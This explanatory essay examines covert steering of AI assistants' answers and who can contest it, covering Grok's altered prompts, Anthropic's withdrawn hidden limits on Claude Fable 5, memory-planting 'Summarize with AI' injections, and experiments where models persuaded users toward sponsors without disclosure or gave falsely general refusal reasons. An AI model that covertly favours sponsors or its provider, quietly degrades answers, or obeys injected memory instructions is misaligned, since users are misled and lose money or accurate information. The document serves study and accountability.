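# Who has standing to contest the covert steering of an AI assistant's answers

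## What covert steering is, and who could be expected to object to it

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The firm that runs it, its provider, controls how it produces answers and can tilt them in favour of an advertiser, the firm's owner, a political cause or a government. Covert steering is deliberate, undisclosed tilting that serves an interest the user did not choose and would not expect.

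People ask AI assistants which product to buy and who is right in an argument. Covert steering of the answers can cost them money or mislead them about public affairs, and they may never find out. The provider may gain from the steering and has little reason to disclose it, so any complaint will probably have to come from someone else. Standing is the legal right to bring a complaint that a court or authority must hear. Users are the obvious candidates, but competing businesses, public authorities, consumer organisations, outside testers and the provider's own employees may also know about the steering or have lost something because of it. American and European law treat these groups differently.

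### How a provider shapes answers

Providers shape the answers of every AI assistant. An assistant runs on a large language model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on a huge body of existing text. The provider chooses that text, then trains the model further by rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions on online speech, lists these stages along with written instructions to the model and automatic filters that act while it is answering.

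The written instructions are the quickest to change. Providers put them in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's question and which the user usually does not see. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* described a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude that included many small patches for problems found after release. One patch had Claude treat Donald Trump as president, because its training data stopped in October 2024. In 2024, Claude's provider, Anthropic, demonstrated a deeper method that reading the system prompt would not reveal. Its researchers found and amplified the parts of the network that correspond to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then recommended spending ten dollars on a drive across the bridge.

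Many assistants also search the web, and the provider can influence which pages they use. Many keep a memory between conversations. According to Microsoft (2026), that memory can hold the user's preferences, details of past projects and explicit rules, such as a request for a formal tone. Anything stored there can affect later answers.

These methods of steering differ mainly in the evidence they leave for anyone who wants to complain. Somebody can copy a line from a system prompt and post it. Further training instead gives the model a tendency, which shows only over many answers and does not reveal who wanted it.

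### The definition and its hard cases

Steering is covert when four conditions all hold: someone intends to shape the answers, the shaping serves an interest other than the user's, nobody tells the user, and the user would not expect it. The last condition depends a good deal on the setting and on what the provider has promised. A customer who opens an airline's chatbot expects to hear about that airline's flights, but OpenAI states that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". The *LLM Civic Discourse Convening Topic Primer* quotes this statement and notes that some scholars think neutrality is the wrong goal.

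A labelled advertisement beside an answer is not covert steering, because the label shows the user who is speaking and why. But the label covers only the advertisement, so if the advertiser's money also changed the wording of the answer, that would still be covert steering. OpenAI has promised that this will not happen in ChatGPT.

A political lean that a model picks up from its training data is not deliberate, at least on the provider's part. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) described a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. It answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers attributed such differences to training text that governments had influenced. They found no evidence that any government had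 set out to influence chatbots, though they expect attempts. If one succeeds, the steering will be deliberate, but the provider may know as little about it as the user does. A provider that measures a lean, finds it convenient and leaves it alone is harder to classify. Its choice is arguably deliberate, but a complainant would need records to show that anyone made it.

Leanings towards brands raise the same difficulty. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek each recommended their top-ranked brand or other entity in 70 to 76 per cent of responses on average, regardless of the type of user or the wording of the question. This could happen without anyone having paid for it, but a paid placement would look much the same from outside.

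A secret instruction to recommend the provider's own products would normally meet all four conditions, but a model can also favour its provider without any instruction that outsiders know of. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for the chance that the AI bubble would pop within five years, in prompts where the user mentioned possibly investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave lower odds when the company was Anthropic, GPT models showed no such bias towards their provider, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 also favoured Anthropic when its name appeared only as a tag on a tweet and the question was about progress by any company, so the bias is not explained just by an investor's choice of company being relevant to the forecast. In the investment case, Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest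 but rarely disclosed that it had affected the estimate.

A model may favor its own company without any order from management. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models preferred the company associated with whichever identity they had just been assigned. On this evidence, own-company bias does not count as covert steering until someone shows that the provider wanted it. That result is uncomfortable, because an investor who gets the rosier forecast is misled whether or not the provider intended it.

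Safety refusals look easier to judge, because an assistant that openly declines to help with a weapon hides nothing. The harder case is when the provider chooses to give a worse answer without telling the user instead of refusing openly, as Anthropic did for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original passage from the system card, the document that Anthropic publishes about a model's safety. For requests about building frontier language models, Anthropic would limit Fable's effectiveness by altering the prompt, intervening in the network's internal workings or applying small amounts of extra training. These measures "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect roughly 0.03 per cent of traffic.

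Researchers protested within hours of the release, and Anthropic apologised and dropped the invisible version, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Flagged requests would now go openly to an older model. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making it robust takes longer, while an invisible one can be narrower and ready sooner.

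The initial policy meets the definition of covert steering, even though Anthropic had disclosed it in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Few people read system cards, so that disclosure does not reach a user who is looking at a weakened answer. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) justifies the restriction on safety grounds, saying the company worries about speeding up other developers who may lack comparable safeguards. It adds that using Claude to develop competing models already breaks its terms. Even with a good motive, the restriction serves the provider's interest rather than the user's. Someone who breaks the terms can expect a refusal, but hardly anyone expects a tool to do worse work on purpose without telling them. The replacement policy does not meet the definition because its restriction is visible to the user.

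Chatbots that repeat a government's restrictions on speech are the hardest to classify. In March 2026 the Oversight Board sent ten models from six providers requests about leaders and institutions in ten jurisdictions, and collected 13,524 responses. Five of the jurisdictions were restrictive and actively punish criticism of authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), while five were permissive and have no laws against it or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). When asked for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about the restrictive group and 14 per cent of those about the permissive group. The queries came from Australia, which was in neither group.

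A user can at least see a refusal, but the reason given for it may be false. One Claude model declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, in one case saying it could not criticise him "or any other political leader", yet it produced all five against Donald Trump. The Board could not determine why, but it lists bias in the training data, side effects of further training, deliberate restriction, or some mixture as possible causes. Its results count somewhat against simple obedience to foreign law as the explanation, since Taiwan, which protects political speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and the models refused to give a political opinion 41 per cent of the time for both groups. The Board also tested the models through developers' interfaces with a generic system prompt, so the figures do not measure how the consumer apps behave. It would be covert steering if a provider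 had trained in this reluctance in order to please a government and let the model cite a general policy that did not exist, but refusal rates cannot establish that this happened.

### Grok in 2025

The best-documented cases concern Grok, the assistant on Elon Musk's social network X. Its provider was Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. Musk advertised Grok as "maximally truth-seeking".

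In February 2025, within days of Grok 3's release, users reported that it called Elon Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation. Other users then found a new line in the instructions for its search results. One of them, Wyatt Walls, quoted it in a post on 23 February: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (MacRumors, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. In *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, Nolan (2025) reported that Babuschkin attributed it to a recent recruit from OpenAI who had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin added that Musk had no part in it. The company removed the line, and Babuschkin took the episode as proof that open prompts work.

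Grok's system prompts were less open than Babuschkin suggested. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that the system prompt contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this was to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. By 13 April, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, and it kept giving a vaguer answer when the reporter rephrased the question. The Decoder suspected an intentional change, but this time its only evidence was Grok's answers.

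For several hours on 14 May, Grok answered questions about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary or the renaming of a streaming service, with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. Users and journalists noticed because the replies were public and plainly off the subject. Many of the replies were later deleted, Platformer reported, and xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The company then said that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not name anyone responsible. In the statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

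In both cases xAI's defence was that an employee had acted without permission. That may matter when a court decides who is to blame, but users still received steered answers, and in each case someone with access to the prompt had written the instruction on purpose. The May version failed because it was clumsy. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa, in measured language, might have stayed in place for months.

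The July episode may not have been steering at all, although it looked like the clearest favouritism of the three. Users of the new Grok 4 noticed that it looked up Musk's opinion before answering controversial questions. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The search steps it displayed included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". Another user saw Grok search for its own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran broader searches and returned a long comparison.

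Willison also had Grok print its system prompt, which called for sources from all sides and contained nothing about consulting Musk. His best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and used the owner's views as a guide to its own. The company gave much the same account. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) describes the repairs. By 13 July, the prompt included a note that this behavior was not the desired policy and that a fix to the underlying model was coming. By 15 July, a new line required answers to come from "your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

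If that account is right, nobody intended the behaviour, so the first condition is not met. The evidence for the account is decent but incomplete. A clean system prompt rules out an instruction there, but someone could still have encouraged the preference in training, which outsiders could not see.

### When an outside company does the steering

Companies other than an assistant's provider also try to steer its answers. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, designed to plant promotional instructions in an assistant's memory. The prompts were usually placed behind a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request includes the promised summary but adds an instruction, such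 as to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant complies, it stores the instruction as though it were the user's own wish. When the user asks about accounting software or a health complaint weeks later, the assistant may mention that company first.

All the companies were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. Free tools supply the code, which is marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory". In *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, the security writer Schneier (2026) compared the practice to search-engine optimisation, the long-established trade of pushing pages up search rankings, and expects it to become big business. Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they worked. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and reports that several of the tricks no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot.

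For the user, this is covert steering like any other, but the provider also has a reason to object, because an outsider is using its product to advertise without paying and making its answers worse. The provider can search for the pattern, block it and publish the result, as Microsoft did. Users can also protect themselves to some extent, since many assistants let them view stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. When the provider itself does the steering, it still has the logs and the engineers to investigate, but it has a reason to say nothing.

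### What a complainant needs

Anyone who wants to contest steering needs to know about it, be able to prove it, and have standing, which is the right to be heard. A tip that an authority is free to ignore does not give the sender standing, and neither does a post on X, however many people read it. The users who exposed the February instruction knew about it and had very good proof in the text itself and a co-founder's confirmation. But their posts gave them no power to make xAI answer, and the company reversed the change by choice.

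People often know something about covert steering but can't prove it. The Decoder's reporter could see in April that Grok's answers had softened but not why. Fable 5's users knew from Anthropic's own document that the company was weakening some answers, but a developer who got a poor reply could not tell whether it belonged to the 0.03 per cent or was poor for some other reason. Courts often want proof that a policy affected a particular person, not just that it exists.

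Different people also tend to meet each of the three needs. Betley and colleagues could show a pro-Anthropic tilt across many answers, but they were only running tests and lost nothing by it. An investor who acted on such an answer may have lost money but would have no reason to suspect the forecast. A rival firm has a motive to run its own tests, though these would not show what the provider intended. The employee who wrote the instruction, or who attended the meeting where someone proposed it, could easily establish that intent, but may have no claim of their own to bring.

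## What users notice, and what they can find by testing

In experiments, most people did not notice when an AI assistant steered them towards a product. People who do not suspect steering will not complain about it, even if the law gives them standing. Users can find out more if they work together to ask an assistant the same question many times and compare the answers. But such tests show only that the answers lean one way, and a complainant will usually need to show why.

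### The bookshop experiment

The largest experiment of this kind, from Princeton, is reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a title from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest, and a person unaffected by the promotion would choose one about 20 per cent of the time.

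Each participant saw one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. In the other four, participants talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The simplest chat version put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. In another, the model was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A labelled version kept that instruction but warned participants in advance that the chatbot would promote some books, and marked those books "Sponsored". In the concealed version, the model was instructed to persuade people without letting them notice.

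| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping their book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Persuasion, labelled | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion, concealed | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

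People chose sponsored books about as often in a chat as on a search page, and the gap between 22.4 and 26.8 per cent could easily be chance. Instructing the model to persuade greatly raised the rate. Labels and a warning lowered it by only 5.7 points, which could also be chance, although the researchers had predicted a real drop. Concealment lowered it by about 20 points because the model used less persuasion, but people still chose sponsored books twice as often as they would have at random.

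After choosing, participants reported whether they had noticed any bias, and those who had then named the books they thought the system favoured. Detection accuracy was the share of those books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed nothing. Most of the low scores came from people who noticed nothing. Only 22.3 per cent reported any bias in the persuasion version, and 14.6 per cent in the concealed one. Those who did were usually right about the books, with accuracies of 80.1 and 68.0 per cent. On the search page, people who reported bias were 24.4 per cent accurate, barely better than guessing. A user's suspicion is therefore decent evidence when an assistant is actively promoting a product, but close to worthless when it has only reordered a list.

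The models' methods help explain why so few people noticed. They wrote more about sponsored books, by an average of 67 words in the persuasion version, and rarely lied outright. The tactics most closely associated with success were adding warnings about the other books and describing those books flatly. This is a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. Still, a user who watches for exaggerated praise may miss these tactics.

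The researchers also offered each participant a dollar in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant difference between versions, so people persuaded by a model seemed to value their choice about as much as anyone else. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the persuasion versions, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first kept it. The fall was just as large in the labelled version, where participants had supposedly known about the promotion all along. A provider would point out that most people stood by their choice, while a complainant would reply that some changed their minds as soon as they learned which books were sponsored.

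The study was limited to one cheap product and a single session, and the researchers asked participants not to look books up elsewhere, which real shoppers can do. They ran the labelled and concealed versions in February 2026 and the other three in January, so comparisons across the two months depend on both sets of recruits being alike. They chose the sponsored books at random, whereas an advertiser would match products to people and might do better. They also wrote the steering instructions themselves, so the results show what such instructions can do, not whether any provider uses them. Group rates cannot identify which people would have chosen a sponsored book anyway, which matters when an individual sues.

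### Other evidence on noticing

An earlier experiment found much more awareness. Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, gave people a hypothetical choice between two products, with a GPT-4 shopping assistant that subtly pushed one of them. About 61 per cent noticed the push, which is probably easier to spot with two products than with dozens of books. The researchers estimated that 36 per cent of participants would have switched products if the assistant had pushed the other way, and the effect remained significant even among those who noticed the push.

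People can also see a brand name without recognising it as an advertisement. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation, picked a relevant product and worked it into the reply. They recruited 179 people for everyday tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and some saw advertisements labelled with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply.

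Between 67 and 88 per cent of participants in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One said it seemed that the chatbot "was just giving suggestions". About half of those shown the advertising label did not notice it, and only a handful clicked on it. With GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without advertisements. When told about the advertising, many called it manipulative.

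Each group had only about 30 people per model, so small differences between groups mean little. The chatbot put an advertisement into every reply where the product was even remotely relevant, averaging almost eight per conversation. A commercial assistant would probably advertise less often, which would annoy people less but make the advertisements harder to spot.

Some participants asked the chatbot why it was mentioning a product, or told it to stop. But a model instructed to promote a product may also have been instructed how to answer that question. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, suggest other signs to look for: faint disclosure labels, little-known brands that seem out of place, and sudden changes of tone. Those signs should expose clumsy advertising, but they would miss a famous brand that pays to stay at the top of the list, or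 an assistant that is merely unenthusiastic about the alternatives.

### How readily models favour a sponsor

A provider can produce this kind of steering with a simple instruction. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, set up 23 models as flight-booking agents. The system prompt named some sponsoring airlines and suggested, but did not require, that the model favour them. A user then asked the model to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's existing preference for an airline would average out. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

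Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 per cent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 per cent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 per cent. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1 per cent of users whose message suggested a privileged background and to 48.6 per cent of those who seemed disadvantaged.

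In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. On average, 65 per cent of those answers did not mention the sponsorship and 21 per cent left out the price. The researchers detected no false statements about fares, flight times or stopovers in these answers, so a user who checked each fact would find nothing wrong.

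The results were worse when the sponsor sold something harmful. The researchers had a user in financial trouble ask for advice, and told ten models to promote payday lenders when necessary for the user's benefit. Nine recommended the lenders more than 60 per cent of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the other models' recommendations.

These were simulations, and the newest models tested date from late 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for the assistants people use in December 2026. The basic finding held up when *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on ten models with openly available weights and on two older OpenAI models from the original set. Without any countermeasure, the open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 per cent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0 per cent.

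They then added a short request to the user's message, asking the model to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 per cent for the open models and to zero for the OpenAI ones. The instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight probably caused much of the drop, although the paper's title credits the table. A version with no table, which gave the same instruction and told the model not to discuss sponsorship, did nearly as well, at 2.4 and 6.5 per cent. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was far less effective, with rates of 20.1 and 16.5 per cent.

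This advice takes little effort and is worth following, but it has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. The models had a complete list of flights, whereas a real assistant that searches for options may drop some before it draws the table. The advice also suits choices that depend mainly on price, and helps much less when someone asks which lender or treatment to trust. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to the user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and Maier and colleagues do not expect comparison shopping to help someone in that position.

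### How users can test together

A single user can rarely tell a steered answer from an ordinary one. A group has a better chance because it can compare the answers different people received and then run a planned test.

Testing can start with conversations that users donate. Volunteers export their chats, remove personal details and send them to the organisers, who look for a product or point of view that turns up surprisingly often. These chats can raise suspicions but are unreliable for measurement, because people tend to donate conversations that annoyed them and they all asked different questions. The organisers need fresh answers to test any pattern they find, since the donated ones will fit a pattern that was drawn from them.

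The next step is a paired test, in which the group asks the same question many times and changes one detail. To test for a favourite brand, they write two product descriptions and swap the brand names between them at random. They also randomise which product comes first, because a model may prefer whatever it reads first. If the assistant favours the same brand name whichever description it is attached to, the name is affecting the answer. The same method works for other details. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put questions about American election procedures to six models and checked whether answers got worse when the user wrote in Spanish.

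The group must then repeat each question, because an assistant often gives the same person different answers to the same question. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of 1,536 answers to shopping questions, found that the recommended products often changed between identical requests. Each repetition should be a new conversation with memory switched off. Otherwise, earlier answers may lead the assistant to repeat itself, and the group would learn little more from fifty answers than from one.

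Testing through the app that people use is slower than automating the tests through the API, the interface that providers sell to developers, but the results are more convincing. In the same audit, the websites that ChatGPT displayed as sources in its consumer version overlapped by only 12.0 per cent on average with those it returned through the API. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8 per cent. A provider could therefore respond to an API test by saying, truthfully, that no ordinary user ever saw those answers.

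The group should also use accounts with different profiles. In the flight experiment, a group of students testing from student accounts might have missed steering aimed at richer customers. Lawfare reports that testers at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, pose as people such as a voter or a worried parent. A real account with months of history is a better test of personalisation than a sentence of role-play, but it is harder to compare with other accounts, so ideally the group uses both. Fortune (2025), covering an MIT study of 16 million election answers, quoted a researcher who advised developers to begin with a fairly generic answer to a political question. If providers did that, one person's test would be better evidence of what everyone else receives.

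Comparing an assistant's current answers with its earlier ones can show when something changed, if somebody kept the earlier answers. States United's *AI and Elections* describes a study that began collecting answers to voters' questions in September 2025. Around 2 February 2026, Google AI began replacing its written summaries with bare lists of links, more so for elections than for several other subjects. A group that started collecting answers in March would have seen the lists but would not have known they were new.

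Users can also compare one assistant with another, but a difference between the two is weak evidence on its own because assistants normally differ. For the same shopping query, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4 per cent of their displayed source websites, and in 76.7 per cent of comparisons they shared none. Comparing assistants is more useful for testing whether a particular problem is avoidable. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's answers picked up sites of unknown origin, while Google's products avoided promoting them. After that, OpenAI could not easily argue that any assistant with web search was bound to use those sites.

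The group needs to decide what counts as favouring a product before it collects any data. When Maier and colleagues had three models classify the same 1,000 answers to the flight question, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 47, 65 or 71 per cent, depending on the classifier. In their first attempt, one classifier ran out of space before giving its classification, so the rate appeared to be 4.7 per cent. If the group publishes its raw answers, others, including the provider, can find mistakes like these.

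### How many answers a test needs

Suppose the group suspects that an assistant favours brand A's vacuum cleaners over brand B's. They write descriptions of two vacuum cleaners that are equal in price and quality. For each trial, they toss one coin to decide which description carries which brand name and another to decide which description comes first. If the names don't affect the assistant's choice, it should pick brand A half the time, even if it picks one description more often than the other.

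The number of trials depends on the size of the preference they hope to find and on the risks they will accept. The usual choices are 5 per cent significance, which means that an indifferent assistant would set off a false alarm in one test out of twenty, and 80 per cent power, which means that the test would catch a real preference of the chosen size four times out of five. If the assistant picks brand A with long-run frequency p, the standard approximation for the number of trials n is:

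n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.5)]²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-curve values for the 5 and 80 per cent. For a 60 per cent preference, the top of the fraction is about 1.39 and the bottom is 0.1, and squaring the fraction gives about 194 trials. In 194 trials, an indifferent assistant would pick brand A about 97 times, and one with a 60 per cent preference about 116 times. The group would report a preference for brand A if it counted about 111 picks or more. Twenty volunteers could run the test in an evening with ten conversations each.

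Small preferences take many more trials to detect. For a preference of 52 per cent, the gap in the denominator is five times smaller than in the 194-trial test, and because the gap is squared, the test needs about 25 times as many trials, or roughly 4,900. No single customer would notice a preference that small, but over a million recommendations it would move 20,000 from one brand to the other. A test with 194 trials would detect it less than one time in ten. So a group that finds nothing in 194 trials can be reasonably confident that there is no strong favouritism, but it has hardly tested for weak favouritism.

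The number of trials needed also rises if nobody knows which brand to suspect. Testing 100 brands at 5 per cent significance would produce about five false alarms even if the assistant were fair. The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of brands, so each is tested at 0.05 per cent. This replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.48, and finding a 60 per cent preference then takes about 463 trials for each brand, or 46,300 in all if every brand has its own trials. Donated conversations are unreliable, but they may suggest which brand to test, and this is the best argument for collecting them first. A good guess about the brand, or a tip from an employee, would reduce the total from 46,300 trials to 194.

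If the assistant favours brand A for only half of the user profiles, a 60 per cent preference in that half becomes 55 per cent in the combined results, and the group needs about 780 trials instead of 194. Testing each kind of profile separately, with a correction for the number of profiles, may be better. Comparing two versions of an assistant also takes more trials than comparing one version with a coin toss, because both rates must be estimated. To detect a rise from 50 to 60 per cent, the group needs about 390 answers from before the change and as many from after it.

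The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and the questions representative. A tester who collects a thousand answers about one pair of vacuum cleaners learns a lot about that comparison but very little about how the assistant compares washing machines. Spreading the trials over many products shows more about the assistant's overall behavior, but it could make a preference harder to detect if it exists only where a sponsor has paid for it.

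### Why a disparity does not prove a decision

If the test comes back with brand A at 60 per cent, the random name swaps rule out the descriptions as the cause, and the 194 trials make luck an unlikely one. That leaves the name itself, and any of several causes could produce the same preference for it. Brand A may appear more often or more favourably in the training text, or have better reviews on the pages that the assistant searched. Someone outside the provider may have flooded the web with praise for it, or the provider may have taken brand A's money.

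Innocent preferences of this kind seem to be common. Zac and Gal, writing in ProMarket, describe an experiment in which 265 people had 15 euros to spend on clothing from Amazon and could keep the change. People who used ordinary ChatGPT or Gemini spent more than those who used a standard search, but got no better quality, judging by customer ratings. The assistants drew their attention to established brands, which tend to charge more, while Amazon's own search favours best-sellers. Nobody had told those two assistants to do this. A third assistant was told to push more expensive items, and it raised spending the most, by more than one euro on average. A test that looked only for a tilt towards expensive brands would have flagged all three assistants without showing which one had been instructed.

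Zac and Gal also report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in the conversations with moderate accuracy. This might help a group choose which conversations to examine first, but it would not settle a dispute, because an assistant can describe a brand warmly for the same innocent reasons that it recommends the brand.

Wu and colleagues could attribute the favouritism they measured to sponsorship only because they controlled the system prompt, which let them assign sponsors at random and rule out an airline's reputation as the cause. Users can assign only brand names, not sponsors. They can partly make up for this by including invented brands, which have no reputation or advertising budget, to check that the test is fair. But that does not help them tell whether an assistant favours a real brand because it is famous or because it paid.

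NewsGuard's audit of election answers shows that a disparity can reveal a lot without establishing its cause. NewsGuard's analysts, who published the audit in Politico on 25 September 2026, asked seven chatbots about election races and checked the answers for citations of twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a site as partisan. In 7.7 per cent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

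The chatbots' rates ranged from 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2 per cent for Grok (7 of 24). Copilot, at 54.2 per cent, and Gemini, at 41.7 per cent, were only three answers apart, far too few to rank one above the other. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, but not a reason to dismiss it.

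The most striking gap was political. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent, or about 61 answers against 20. A gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, but it does not prove that the providers favoured the left. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, so an assistant that picked pages with no regard to politics would also cite them more often. That may not explain the whole gap, and the audit cannot rule out a political preference as well.

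A coin toss is the wrong comparison here. Two identical vacuum cleaners should each be chosen half the time, but nobody knows what share of citations a partisan site should get. One sensible approach is to compare the assistant with something else that draws on the same web. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run jointly with NewsGuard, that did this for media controlled by or aligned with foreign states. AI answers cited such sites at largely the same rates as search engines linked to them. If an assistant had cited them five times as often, the web alone would be a poor explanation, and the provider should have to explain the difference. But search engines also have owners and biases, so a match with them is only moderately reassuring.

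An outsider can also cause a disparity on purpose. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI to build an election site, the Ballot Brief, to influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22 per cent of its election answers and Copilot in 75 per cent. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief. For the voter this may well be covert steering, but a test of Copilot alone would make Microsoft look responsible. Microsoft has known about the problem since the Post's report, so if the figure stays at 75 per cent, it will be harder to call that an accident.

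The timing of a change in an assistant's answers can help outsiders infer that someone decided to make it. When Google AI switched to lists of links, most often for election questions, somebody at Google had very probably changed something, because new web pages would not change the format of answers overnight. When asked why, Google AI's answer was that the change improved accuracy and also made AI search easier to earn money from. A model's account of its owner's motives may be only a plausible guess, so both explanations are weak evidence of Google's reasons.

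A group that notices a suspicious pattern can strengthen its case by looking for details that innocent causes would not explain. A preference that appears in the week a brand signs an advertising deal, disappears when the deal ends and never shows up in a rival assistant would be hard to blame on old training text, though the evidence would still be circumstantial. The instruction that users found in Grok's prompt in February 2025 settled the question of intent, which no number of paired tests could have done. If nobody leaks such an instruction, a complainant needs inside access or an authority that can demand the records. Careful testing at least shows them which weeks and which questions to ask about.

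## Independent evaluators and the access they need

An independent evaluator is a body outside the provider that tests the provider's systems and reports what it finds. If the provider lets it read system prompts, training data and internal records, it can sometimes prove steering that users can only suspect. But in 2026 the evaluators with this access were mostly looking for other dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, while the groups that tested assistants for political or commercial bias could only question them and examine their answers. An evaluator that finds steering will usually need someone else to bring the complaint, because the steering hasn't harmed the evaluator itself.

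### What each kind of access can prove

Suppose an assistant picks brand A's vacuum cleaner in 60 per cent of paired tests. An evaluator that can only ask the assistant questions can run more tests than a group of volunteers, and can work out which users and products the preference affects. But it can't tell whether the assistant favours brand A because the brand is famous or because the company paid.

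If the system prompt contains a line about brand A, reading it could quickly settle the matter. A prompt without such a line proves much less, since the provider could have created the preference in training or in the software that selects web pages. Logs are more useful than one copy of the prompt, because the text that reaches the model can differ between users and from day to day. With full logs, an evaluator could check whether brand A's name first appeared on the day an advertising contract began, or appeared only in richer users' conversations.

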